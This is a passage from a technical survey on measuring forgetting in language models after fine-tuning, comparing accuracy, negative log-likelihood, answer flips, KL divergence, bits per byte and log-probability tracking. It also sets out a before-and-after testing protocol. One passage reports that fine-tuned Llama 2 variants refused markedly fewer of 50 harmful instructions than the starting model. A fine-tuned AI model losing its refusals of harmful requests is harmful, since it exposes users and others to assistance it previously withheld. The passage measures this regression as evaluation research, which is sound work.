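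But the first term can also reflect knowledge. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 different collections of text and tested which measurements on small models predicted which larger models would be most accurate. At most small scales, the raw probability of the correct answer, or of all the options together, predicted this at least as well as any other measure. They suggest that a high total may reflect exposure to the subject, since even the wrong options tend to be relevant to it. By the same logic, a falling total after fine-tuning could mean that the model has become less familiar with the subject. However, their results come from pretraining, and the measures that compare options tended to predict better as the small models' compute approached that of the larger ones.

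Accuracy can even improve while NLL rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a conventional model with 1 billion weights trained for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Late in training, the NLL of both the correct and the wrong options rose, but the wrong options' NLL rose faster, so the gap between them kept widening, and accuracy continued to improve.

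### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined what each stage of multiple-choice scoring discards. They wanted to explain why pretraining loss follows the amount of computation so predictably when benchmark accuracy does not. The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the correct answer and has three steps:

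1. Exponentiating the log-likelihood gives the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write.
2. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the option-normalised probability.
3. Comparing that probability with those of the other options gives a score of 1 if it is the largest and 0 otherwise.

The first step loses no information, because taking a logarithm reverses it. The second makes the result depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well, and the third keeps only which option ranked first.

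For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the score correlated with pretraining compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was log-likelihood, about 40% when it was option-normalised probability, and fewer still when it was accuracy. These percentages come from pretraining and don't measure how quickly fine-tuning damages a model, but the three steps are the same for any model.

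They traced the weaker correlations to the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct option has a probability of 0.40, it ranks first when three wrong options have 0.20 each, but second when one wrong option has 0.50 and the other two have 0.05 each. Both cases have the same NLL and the same total probability on wrong options, but only the first counts as correct. In the models they tested, items with similar probabilities for the correct answer could differ by orders of magnitude in the probabilities of the wrong ones.

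Averaging over a large test does not solve this problem, because the result on each item depends on its strongest wrong option. To measure how close a model is to losing accuracy, a tester needs the log-probability of every option on every item, not just the average NLL of the correct answers.

### When gains cancel losses

A flip is an item whose answer changes from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, between two models. In this invented test, two of the five items are flips after fine-tuning.

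| Item | Correct option, before → after | Strongest wrong option, before → after | Result | Change in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.05 → 0.20 | stays correct | +0.41 |
| 2 | 0.80 → 0.45 | 0.10 → 0.30 | stays correct | +0.58 |
| 3 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.35 → 0.70 | becomes incorrect | +1.10 |
| 4 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.30 | becomes correct | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.60 → 0.80 | stays incorrect | +0.69 |

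Accuracy is 60% both times, because the gain on item 4 offsets the loss on item 3. The average NLL rises from 0.93 to 1.42, and the geometric mean probability of the correct answer falls from 0.40 to 0.24. Two thirds of the rise in NLL comes from items 1, 2 and 5, which are scored the same both times. Harmon and colleagues count losses and gains separately, which would reveal the two flips but not that the correct answers to these three items became less likely.

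In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models, mainly by storing their weights at lower precision. Accuracy on seven tests changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and wrong, in roughly equal numbers each way. One might expect random damage to destroy more correct answers than it creates, because on a four-option item a correct answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one way to become correct.

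They found that wrong answers change more easily than correct ones. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model gave its first choice a higher probability than its second by an average of 0.758 when the first choice was correct and 0.434 when it was wrong. After one form of 4-bit compression, 5.0% of the model's correct answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong answers. In all 25 combinations of model and compression method that they report for MMLU, wrong answers changed more often than correct ones, by factors of about 1.5 to 5.

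At those two rates, a model with 60% accuracy would lose correct answers on 3.0% of all items and change wrong answers on 5.3%. If a third of the changed wrong answers landed on the correct option, the model would gain correct answers on 1.8% of all items. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of the items had switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that the share landing on the correct option is usually higher than a third, which brings gains and losses closer together.

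Fine-tuning pushes the weights in a consistent direction, so there is less reason to expect gains and losses in correct answers to balance than with compression, whose errors are roughly random. The Gemma model trained on tool use, for example, lost far more correct answers than it gained. But a flat score does not rule out many answers changing from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right. For this reason, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), also on compression, treats accuracy as a weaker signal than the number of changed answers.

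The average NLL can hide changes in the same way. If the log-probability of the correct answer falls by 0.5 on half the items and rises by 0.5 on the other half, the average stays the same. Dutta and colleagues make this argument about perplexity, which is the exponential of the average NLL. Comparing the two models item by item reveals these changes.

### When accuracy falls but the likelihood does not

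The NLL of the correct answer can also improve while accuracy falls. For example, if the probability of the correct option rises from 0.40 to 0.45, one wrong option rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and the other two fall from a combined 0.40 to 0.05, the NLL improves from 0.916 to 0.799, but the model now chooses the wrong option.

Learning the answer format can have a similar effect. Suppose the four letters initially have half of the total probability, and the correct letter has half of that. Its raw probability is 0.25 and its NLL is 1.386. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to reply with a letter every time, but the correct letter's share falls to 0.40 and a wrong letter's rises to 0.45. The NLL improves to 0.916 because the first term falls to zero, which outweighs the increase in the second. Accuracy and the option-normalised NLL both get worse.

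Wiegreffe and colleagues observed a similar conflict when they varied the prompts without changing the models' weights. For OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which are not instruction-tuned, prompts that raised the total probability of the listed options tended to give lower accuracy on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.84 for both models. For the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5, the correlation was 1.00, so a higher total probability does not indicate higher accuracy in every model.

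Accuracy and likelihood can diverge more sharply when a model has to write out its reasoning. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports an attempt to make a model forget how to solve certain mathematics problems. The stronger of two versions reduced the number the model solved from 45 to 22 out of 150. The log-probability of the worked solutions fell by an average of 0.143 per token, but that of the short final answers rose by 0.975. After the milder version, the model solved 37, and the final answer had not become less likely for any of the eight problems it could no longer solve. The model could still assign high probability to the final answer while failing to write a solution that reached it. These results show that the likelihood of a short answer is a poor substitute for testing whether the model can work the answer out. They do not show how often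 ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect, because the unlearning was deliberate.

### A margin condition for forgetting a fact

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use the margin to explain why learning new facts can make a model forget old ones. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of facts it already knew and facts it did not. Accuracy on other facts it had reliably known fell about 15 points from its peak, but remained stable when they trained only on known facts.

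Their explanation treats factual knowledge as a matrix $W$ that turns a subject into scores for possible answers. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The score of an answer is its logit:

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

For example, the subject Milan, $x_h$, has the stored answer Italy, $a_h$. The margin before fine-tuning, $m_h$, is Italy's score minus the highest score of any wrong country.

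Let $\delta_y$ be the total change that fine-tuning makes to the score of $y$ for Milan. The model forgets the fact if, for some wrong country $y$,

$$\delta_y - \delta_{a_h} > s_{a_h}(x_h) - s_y(x_h)$$

For the strongest wrong country, the right-hand side is $m_h$. For the others it is at least as large, because they start no closer to Italy. (The paper uses $m_h$ for every wrong answer, which makes the condition necessary but not always sufficient.)

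A training step on one new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the score of $y$ for Milan by

$$\delta_y^{(j)} = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions, and $\rho_{jh}$ is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. If the model learns that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, the score for Greece also rises for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. Learning the same fact about a random identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee should affect Milan much less.

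For $M$ new facts, Kaplan and colleagues arrive at an approximate probability of forgetting:

$$P_{\text{forget}} \approx g(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_h}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \rho_{1h}^2 + \dots + \rho_{Mh}^2$$

The key and answer vectors have length $d$. Because $g$ is decreasing, forgetting should increase with the learning rate and the accumulated overlap $S_h$, and decrease with the margin, though only part of the derivation is a proof.

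| Step | Status | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one training step | Proved | $W$ can change freely; the keys stay fixed |
| Adding up the effects of all new facts | First-order approximation | Small changes to the weights |
| Formula for the average change and upper bound on its variance | Proved | Randomly oriented answer vectors; every new fact has a different answer; none shares the old fact's answer; for the bounds, limited initial probability on each answer |
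| Probability of forgetting | Heuristic | The random part of the change is roughly Gaussian; the compact formula also leaves out the average change |

Kaplan and colleagues' experiments break two of the assumptions, because the new facts repeat the same country names, which also appear in the old facts. They say the variance bound still holds with a larger constant. They use the final formula only to predict which facts are more at risk, not how many the model will forget.

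Those predictions agree with their results on overlap. After training on 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 2.1 points when the new subjects were random identifiers and by 10.3 points when they resembled real place names. Two intermediate kinds of name caused drops of 3.8 and 7.2 points, with the larger drop for the kind more similar to real cities. But even the random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, compared with 0.71 for the most realistic names, so the keys were far from unrelated. The experiments also didn't vary the margin, so they don't test its effect directly. The compression results of Dutta and colleagues are more direct evidence that answers with a small margin change more easily.

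In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested the first-order approach more directly by tracking the margins of individual facts during LoRA fine-tuning. They made small changes to the weights, measured the effect on each margin, and assumed that larger changes would have proportionally larger effects. For new test changes, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.974 to 0.998 at their standard learning rate. Yet five predictions about forgetting based on this model failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had validated the model. The proportional relationship also depended on plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, a very common optimizer for fine-tuning, it stopped holding after about ten steps.

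Su and Zhang had more success with an upper limit on the risk to each fact. They first run the training once and record $a$, the smallest distance between the fact's margin and a boundary of 0.01. They also estimate $R$, which measures how much the margin's sensitivity to weight changes varies during training. If $a' = a - R$ is positive, the probability that the margin crosses the boundary in another run is at most

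$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{a'^2}{2(V + c\,a'/3)}\right)$$

$V$ is a cautious estimate of the variance caused by the order of the training examples, and $c$ is the largest effect a single step can have. The proof covers a linear approximation of the margin, so Su and Zhang checked the limit on real models. It held in all 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. When they ignored changes in sensitivity by setting $R$ to zero, it failed in 14 of the combinations, always on facts where $R$ was at least as large as $a$. A fact can start with a large margin and still be at risk if its sensitivity changes enough during training, although most such facts survived.

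## Which measures detect damage that accuracy misses

Five measures can reveal changes that accuracy misses. The NLL of the correct answer and bits per byte compare the fine-tuned model with an answer key, so they can show whether it got better or worse. Cross-entropy to the starting model's predictions and KL divergence measure how far it has moved from the starting model, but not whether the move did any harm. The fifth measure, counting flips, requires both an answer key and the starting model's answers. Dutta and colleagues make a similar distinction between capability metrics, such as accuracy, and distance metrics, such as KL divergence and flips.

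### Three changes under five measures

Let $p_0$ be the starting model's probabilities and $p_1$ the fine-tuned model's. Cross-entropy to the starting model's predictions is $-\ln p_1(\hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the starting model's top choice. The calculation is the same as for NLL, with the starting model's answer in place of the correct one. KL divergence takes in every option:

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_y p_0(y) \ln \frac{p_0(y)}{p_1(y)}$$

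It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical, and it gives the most weight to options that had high probability under the starting model. The next table shows all five measures for three invented items with single-letter answers. Each list of probabilities starts with the correct option.

| | Correct answer weakens | Model corrects an error | One error replaces another |
|---|---|---|---|
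| Before | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 |
| After | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 |
| Flip | no | yes, a gain | no |
| Change in NLL | +0.56 | −1.95 | 0 |
| Change in bits per byte | +0.81 | −2.81 | 0 |
| Change in cross-entropy to the starting prediction | +0.56 | +1.95 | +1.95 |
| KL divergence | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

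When the correct answer becomes less likely but still ranks first, accuracy and flips do not change, while the other measures all rise. When the model corrects an error, KL divergence is more than six times as high as in the first case, although the model has improved. When one error replaces another, NLL and bits per byte do not change. That may be the right result for a test of knowledge, since the model was wrong both before and after, but someone who needs consistent answers across versions would want to detect the change.

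| Measure | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL of the correct answer | Answer key, log-probabilities | Correct answers becoming less likely | Changes among wrong answers; failures in written reasoning |
| Bits per byte | As for NLL, plus each answer's length in bytes | As for NLL; also works on reference solutions and ordinary text | As for NLL |
| Cross-entropy to the starting model's predictions | The starting model's predictions, the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities | Any loss of probability from what the starting model would have answered | Whether the change is an improvement |
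| KL divergence | Probability distributions from both models | Any shift in the distribution | Whether the change is an improvement |
| Flips | Answer key, item-by-item results from both models | Losses and gains that cancel in the average | Weakening that leaves the answer unchanged; changes among wrong answers |

Flips are the only one of the five measures that doesn't need probabilities, so they also work on written answers and on commercial models that return only text. The unlearning experiment in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* showed that NLL can miss damage to written answers.

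### The starting model's answers as the reference

Kalajdzievski argues for measuring forgetting against the starting model instead of an answer key. He trained Llama 2 7B chat on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as before on only 67.2% of the questions.

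Some of these changes replace one wrong answer with another, so the two models succeed or fail on different questions in fewer than the 32.8% of cases that Kalajdzievski reports. Changes from right to wrong exceed changes from wrong to right by 2.1 points, and together they cannot exceed 32.8 points, so between 2.1% and 17.5% of the questions went from right to wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that including changes among wrong answers raised their count of changed ARC answers by 41%. If the same ratio held here, about 12.7% of the questions went from right to wrong and 10.6% from wrong to right. The 95% interval on the accuracy difference would then be about 2.8 points either way, which is more than the 2.1-point drop, so the accuracy scores alone could not establish that the model had got worse.

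The paper gives three reasons for not using the true answers as the reference:

1. The starting model may do badly on the test. It then has little knowledge to lose, and the loss is poor both before and after, which dilutes the measurement.
2. Fine-tuning may improve some items while damaging others, and the average conceals the damage.
3. The starting model may give the true answer much less probability than its own prediction, and fine-tuning may barely move these low probabilities.

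All three are reasons not to rely on the NLL of the correct answer. Suppose the starting model gives a probability of 0.60 to its own answer and 0.10 to the correct one, and fine-tuning lowers the 0.60 to 0.30 but leaves the 0.10 unchanged. The NLL of the correct answer stays at 2.303, while cross-entropy to the starting prediction rises by 0.693.

To study forgetting more broadly, Kalajdzievski applied the measure to Wikipedia text, with the starting model's predicted next token as the target at each position. He trained LoRA versions of the model at six ranks from 8 to 256, on OpenOrca or on 100 news articles published after the model's pretraining. Forgetting, $\mathcal{L}_f$, was close to a straight-line function of the loss on the fine-tuning data, $\mathcal{L}_{ft}$:

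$$\mathcal{L}_f \approx 2.05 - 1.73\,\mathcal{L}_{ft} \ \text{(OpenOrca)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_f \approx 3.13 - 1.06\,\mathcal{L}_{ft} \ \text{(news)}$$

These lines explain 94.5% and 97.4% of the variance. On OpenOrca, each reduction of 0.1 in the training objective came with about 0.17 more forgetting, with little dependence on rank. Forgetting also grew with the number of trained weights $P$ and the number of training steps $N$, following a shifted power law:

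$$\mathcal{L}_f(P,N) = s - c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

The other symbols are constants fitted to each dataset. Kalajdzievski concludes that stopping early or training fewer weights cannot avoid forgetting at a given level of performance on the new data. The evidence comes from a single starting model. The measure also counts any change from the old predictions as forgetting, so some of what it counts may be harmless changes of wording.

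The results of his safety check are harder to dismiss. He gave 50 harmful instructions to the starting model and to the rank-8 versions, which had forgotten least. The starting model refused 32 and the news model 24. The OpenOrca model refused only 16, although its accuracy on ARC had hardly changed. Neither fine-tuned model refused any instruction that the starting model had accepted.

The best reply to Kalajdzievski is that a model can move away from its starting point without getting worse. Llama 2 chat got 45.9% of the ARC questions wrong before fine-tuning, and agreeing with those answers afterward means repeating a mistake. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) removed weights from Gemma-3-4B in two ways that produced the same KL divergence from the original model on GSM8K, 0.10, and nearly the same number of changed predictions. One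 version lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

On items that the starting model answered correctly, Kalajdzievski's measure and the NLL of the correct answer are identical for single-letter options, because the model's prediction is the correct answer. Computing NLL separately for these items addresses his first and third reasons, and separating the items that got worse from those that improved addresses the second. However, selecting these items can exaggerate the damage, because some were lucky guesses, and even a harmless random change to the model would tend to lower the probabilities of their correct answers. Harmon and colleagues correct their flip counts for the same problem.

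Kalajdzievski's measure also has an awkward zero point. A starting model that gives its top choice a probability of 0.70 scores 0.357 against itself, so only the rise above that value reflects fine-tuning. KL divergence avoids this. If the target is the starting model's whole distribution instead of its top choice, cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p_0(y)\ln p_1(y) = H(p_0) + \text{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)$$

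$H(p_0)$ is the entropy of the starting model's distribution, which fine-tuning does not affect. KL divergence is what remains after subtracting it.

### Flips and divergence in compressed models

The most detailed work on flips and KL divergence concerns compression, where the aim is to copy the original model as closely as possible, so any distance from it is a fault. Dutta and colleagues found that the two measures ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.981. They recommend flips as the simpler measure, since counting them takes no more work than computing accuracy.

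When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama 2 13B one by one, MMLU accuracy changed little at first, but the number of flips grew almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. Flips were also more common on harder tests. One form of 4-bit compression flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. On GSM8K, where the models write out their solutions, two forms of compression flipped between 12% and 30% of answers. In open-ended conversations graded by GPT-4, the models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, which suggests that the flips were a sign of wider damage.

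Felicio asked how many decisions a given divergence implies. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. Here a flip is any position in a text where the model's most probable next token changes, whether or not either token is right. The number of these changes closely followed total variation, a third way of measuring distance:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_0(y) - p_1(y)|$$

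The share of top tokens that changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. At a total variation of 0.04, therefore, about 4% of top tokens had changed.

KL divergence can't be interpreted as directly. If a small disturbance shifts the logits by $\epsilon$, the gap between the top two tokens also shifts in proportion to $\epsilon$, but KL divergence grows with $\epsilon^2$. The number of flips therefore grows with the square root of KL divergence, and the conversion factor varied about fourfold across models and texts. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL divergence over all tokens. An average of 0.01 over 100 tokens can mean a divergence of 0.01 at every token, which might flip several of them, or a divergence of 1 at one token and none elsewhere, which can flip only one.

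This makes KL values from different reports hard to compare. Among pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL in 11% of pairs when the models or texts differed, but in only 0.2% when both were the same. Total variation gave the wrong order in about 1% of the pairs with different models or texts. Ranking compressed versions of one model by KL divergence on the same test therefore carries little risk.

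Neither study tested fine-tuning. Felicio's ratio depends on compression disturbing the logits roughly like random noise, and the paper warns that anyone using it on fine-tuned models must check it first. One of its results does carry over, because it makes no assumption about how the model changed. Suppose the starting model gives its top token 0.50 and the runner-up 0.30. For another token to take first place, the probability that the old leader loses and the probability that the new one gains must together be at least 0.20. Neither can exceed the total variation, which must therefore be at least 0.10. Averaging over a text gives a limit on the share of tokens that flip:

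$$\text{flip} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\text{TV}}{h}$$

For any positive $h$, $F(h)$ is the share of positions where the starting model's lead is smaller than $h$. If 10% of positions have a lead below 0.2 and the total variation is 0.01, at most 20% of tokens can have changed. This limit is loose, since the share of tokens that changed in Felicio's experiments was typically 16% of the limit.

Flips after ordinary fine-tuning are easy to find, though no one has studied their relation to divergence in the same detail. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen-2-7B on mathematics data lowered its accuracy on the MATH test from 46.2% to 39.7%. About 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have gone the other way. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), overall scores improved after SFT or reinforcement learning, yet 6.1% to 16% of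 questions went from right to wrong. The models also switched back and forth between right and wrong answers during training, so some of the flips in any before-and-after comparison may depend on the step at which training stopped.

### Bits per byte

Bits per byte is the NLL of an answer, converted to base-2 logarithms and divided by the answer's length in bytes:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}}$$

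In the mineral question, "luster" has an NLL of 2.4 and is six bytes long, which gives 0.58 bits per byte. The conversion is fixed for any one answer, so it adds no information about whether that answer became more or less likely, but it keeps long answers from dominating an average. A tester can also use bits per byte on tasks without answer options, by measuring the probability of a reference solution to a mathematics problem or of a correct program.

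The main evidence for bits per byte comes from *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), which studied pretraining. It compared 25 models, each with a billion weights and trained on a different collection of text. A test's signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores, and its noise is how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints. Both are divided by the average score. A high ratio of signal to noise means that the test separates models by more than the random variation within a single run.

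| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio with the usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |

The usual score is accuracy on the three multiple-choice tests, the share of exact answers on GSM8K and the share of working programs on MBPP. The small models' usual scores on GSM8K and MBPP are near zero, but the probability of a correct solution can still rise and fall, which explains part of the improvement on these two tests. These results therefore give no reason to expect a sixfold or twentyfold gain in sensitivity when checking for forgetting in an instruction-tuned model that already solves most of GSM8K. The signal here is also a difference between pretraining datasets, not damage from fine-tuning.

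Small differences in accuracy may be noise. Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, the ARC-Challenge accuracy of billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 points.

A measure that is more sensitive than accuracy may still be a poor predictor of it. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the accuracy of large pretrained models from smaller ones. Predicting accuracy directly from the amount of computation worked better than first predicting a quantity such as the log-probability of the correct answer and then converting it to accuracy, because the errors of the two steps add up. Likewise, a rise in NLL after fine-tuning is good evidence that correct answers became less likely, but it doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy the model will lose.

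Bits per byte can also measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), a paper on making models unlearn chosen material, reports scores for eight versions of a model. Seven scored 0.35 or 0.36 on HellaSwag, although their bits per byte on Wikipedia text ranged from 0.841 to 0.961. HellaSwag accuracy alone would have missed this difference, but ARC-Easy accuracy showed it, as the version with the lowest bits per byte scored 0.53 and the other six scored between 0.45 and 0.48.

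The eighth version had collapsed completely, which was obvious from its score of almost 27 bits per byte. On MMLU it scored 0.25, slightly above the 0.23 or 0.24 of the working versions. All eight were at about the level of random guessing, so the collapse could not lower accuracy much further.

### Log-probability tracking

Log-probabilities can also show that a model has changed, without the need for test questions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect when companies change a model without changing its name. They send the letter "x" several times and record the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They repeat the request because servers return slightly different values for identical requests. To compare two models, they average each token's values separately for each model. The test statistic is the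 mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They then shuffle the samples between the models many times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

The tracking method was tested on 290 altered versions of five open models, some fine-tuned, some with random noise added and some with weights removed. It scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Sampling answers to 100 MMLU algebra questions scored 0.878, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Hourly checks would cost about $332 a year with sampling, compared with 14 cents with tracking. Tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning on one example.

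Chauvin and colleagues found LoRA fine-tuning hard to detect with any of the methods they tried, which they attribute to the small size of the weight changes. In the smallest model, one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights by $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ in total, and LoRA needed 256 steps to move them about as far. They used a rank of 8 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is very low for LoRA, and trained on conversations similar to what the models already produced. The result is weak evidence about normal LoRA runs, which move the weights much further.

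Unlike the other measures, tracking can only confirm that two models differ. This is useful for checking that a provider has not replaced a model in the middle of an evaluation. But the reply to "x" contains no information about whether the model can still answer chemistry questions, and tracking should flag a successful fine-tuning run as reliably as a damaging one.

### Accuracy and likelihood after the same fine-tuning

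There is little direct evidence that the NLL of the correct answer reveals forgetting earlier than accuracy does on ARC, MMLU or HellaSwag. Testing this would mean fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on narrow data and reporting both measures, but published results of this kind are hard to find. Even researchers who define forgetting by likelihood tend to report accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as a rise in the NLL of old tasks, but its main comparison of training methods gives changes in benchmark scores. For instance, after SFT on invented author biographies, Qwen3-4B lost 19.6 points on MMLU and 7.3 on HellaSwag.

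The nearest comparison is in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA on five tasks in a row (programming, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing), with 500 examples each. They let only 10% of the numbers in LoRA's $B$ matrices change, and compared choosing those numbers at random with choosing the ones that had the largest gradients on a separate set of instructions. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on the first four tasks, from just after the model had learned each one to the end of the sequence.

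The loss rose by 0.294 with random selection and by 0.449 with gradient selection, a difference of 0.155. It rose less with random selection in all seven repetitions, and a second set of runs on different hardware gave a difference of 0.152. Accuracy did not separate the two methods. The average difference was 0.94 points in favour of gradient selection (95% interval −2.91 to 4.80), and in single repetitions it ranged from about 7 points in one direction to 6 in the other.

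This result would be expected if loss is the more sensitive measure, but the comparison is uneven because loss covers four tasks and accuracy covers only medicine and law, the two with fixed answer options. About 80% of the difference in loss came from medicine, and there was no reliable difference on law, so averaging accuracy across the two tasks may have diluted an effect on medicine. Each task had only 100 test questions, and a larger test might have found a difference. The tasks also measure what the model had just learned, rather than general abilities it had before fine-tuning.

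When forgetting is severe, the choice of measure matters less. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) measures forgetting in GPT-2 Large by the logits of the correct answers, then checks the result on 994 multiple-choice questions about the same facts. Accuracy also fell, from 92.2% to 40.0%.

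## How to test a model before and after fine-tuning

A before-and-after test has six steps, and the tester should complete the first two before training begins:

1. Choose the abilities that must survive, and write down the largest acceptable loss on each.
2. Fix the items, prompts, chat template, scoring rule and numerical precision.
3. Score the starting model.
4. Score several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.
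5. Save the log-probability of every option on every item, for every model.
6. Compare each checkpoint with the starting model item by item.

### Abilities and tolerated losses

The choice of abilities to test should depend on what the model will have to do, not on which benchmarks are already installed. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 400 questions about recent news. Its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on MMLU and 0.5 on HellaSwag. But it fell from 58.6% to 36.8% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true statements over common misconceptions, and from 53.3% to 43.4% on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

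Multiple-choice tests are an especially poor substitute for tests of long reasoning. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B on medical examination questions and measured these changes in accuracy:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86.4% | 91.4% |
| HellaSwag | 50.6% | 87.8% |
| MMLU | 60.4% | 75.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 53.2% | 26.4% |
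| GSM8K (school word problems) | 93.0% | 1.1% |

Someone who ran only the first three tests would have concluded that the model had improved in general. Even those gains are doubtful, because the low starting scores here may partly reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't read. When Zhu and colleagues tested the older Qwen3-4B-Base using log-probabilities instead of written answers, it scored 74% on HellaSwag and 71% on MMLU.

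Each ability needs its own limit, because an average over all the tests can hide this kind of damage. When Abro and Tahir trained the same model on yes-or-no reading questions, its average score on nine other tests rose from 64.0% to 74.8%, while its MATH-500 score fell from 53.2% to 44.8%. In 13 of their 14 combinations of model and training task, the score on at least one test fell by 3 points or more.

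It is best to set these limits in advance, because a tester who has already seen a 2-point loss can easily find a reason to accept it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) applies this rule to changes in a model's behaviour, such as its willingness to comply with harmful requests. He also asks anyone who finds no change to state how large a change the test could have missed.

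A limit on accuracy is easier to choose than a limit on NLL, because NLL has no fixed relation to the number of wrong answers. One way to choose an NLL limit is to adapt a method from Kaplan, who fine-tuned models on data with increasing shares of harmful advice to see how sensitive his test was. Someone testing retention could measure the NLL of a deliberately overtrained checkpoint, find out how badly it performs in use, and set the limit well below that checkpoint's NLL.

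### Keeping everything but the weights the same

A chat template is the set of markers that mark where the user's message ends and an instruction-tuned model's reply begins. If the tester applies it to only one of the two models, the comparison mixes the effect of the template with the effect of training. This can happen by accident, because evaluation software usually reads the template from the model's folder, and fine-tuning software may have saved a different version there. The tester can detect this by comparing the exact tokens each model receives for a few items.

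The scoring rule matters most when the options differ in length. If fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, answer-text scoring lowers a ten-token option's score by 1.0 and a two-token option's score by 0.2. The shorter option may then get the highest score even though the model's knowledge of the subject is unchanged. The tester should also choose between summed NLL and bits per byte before seeing which gives the better result.

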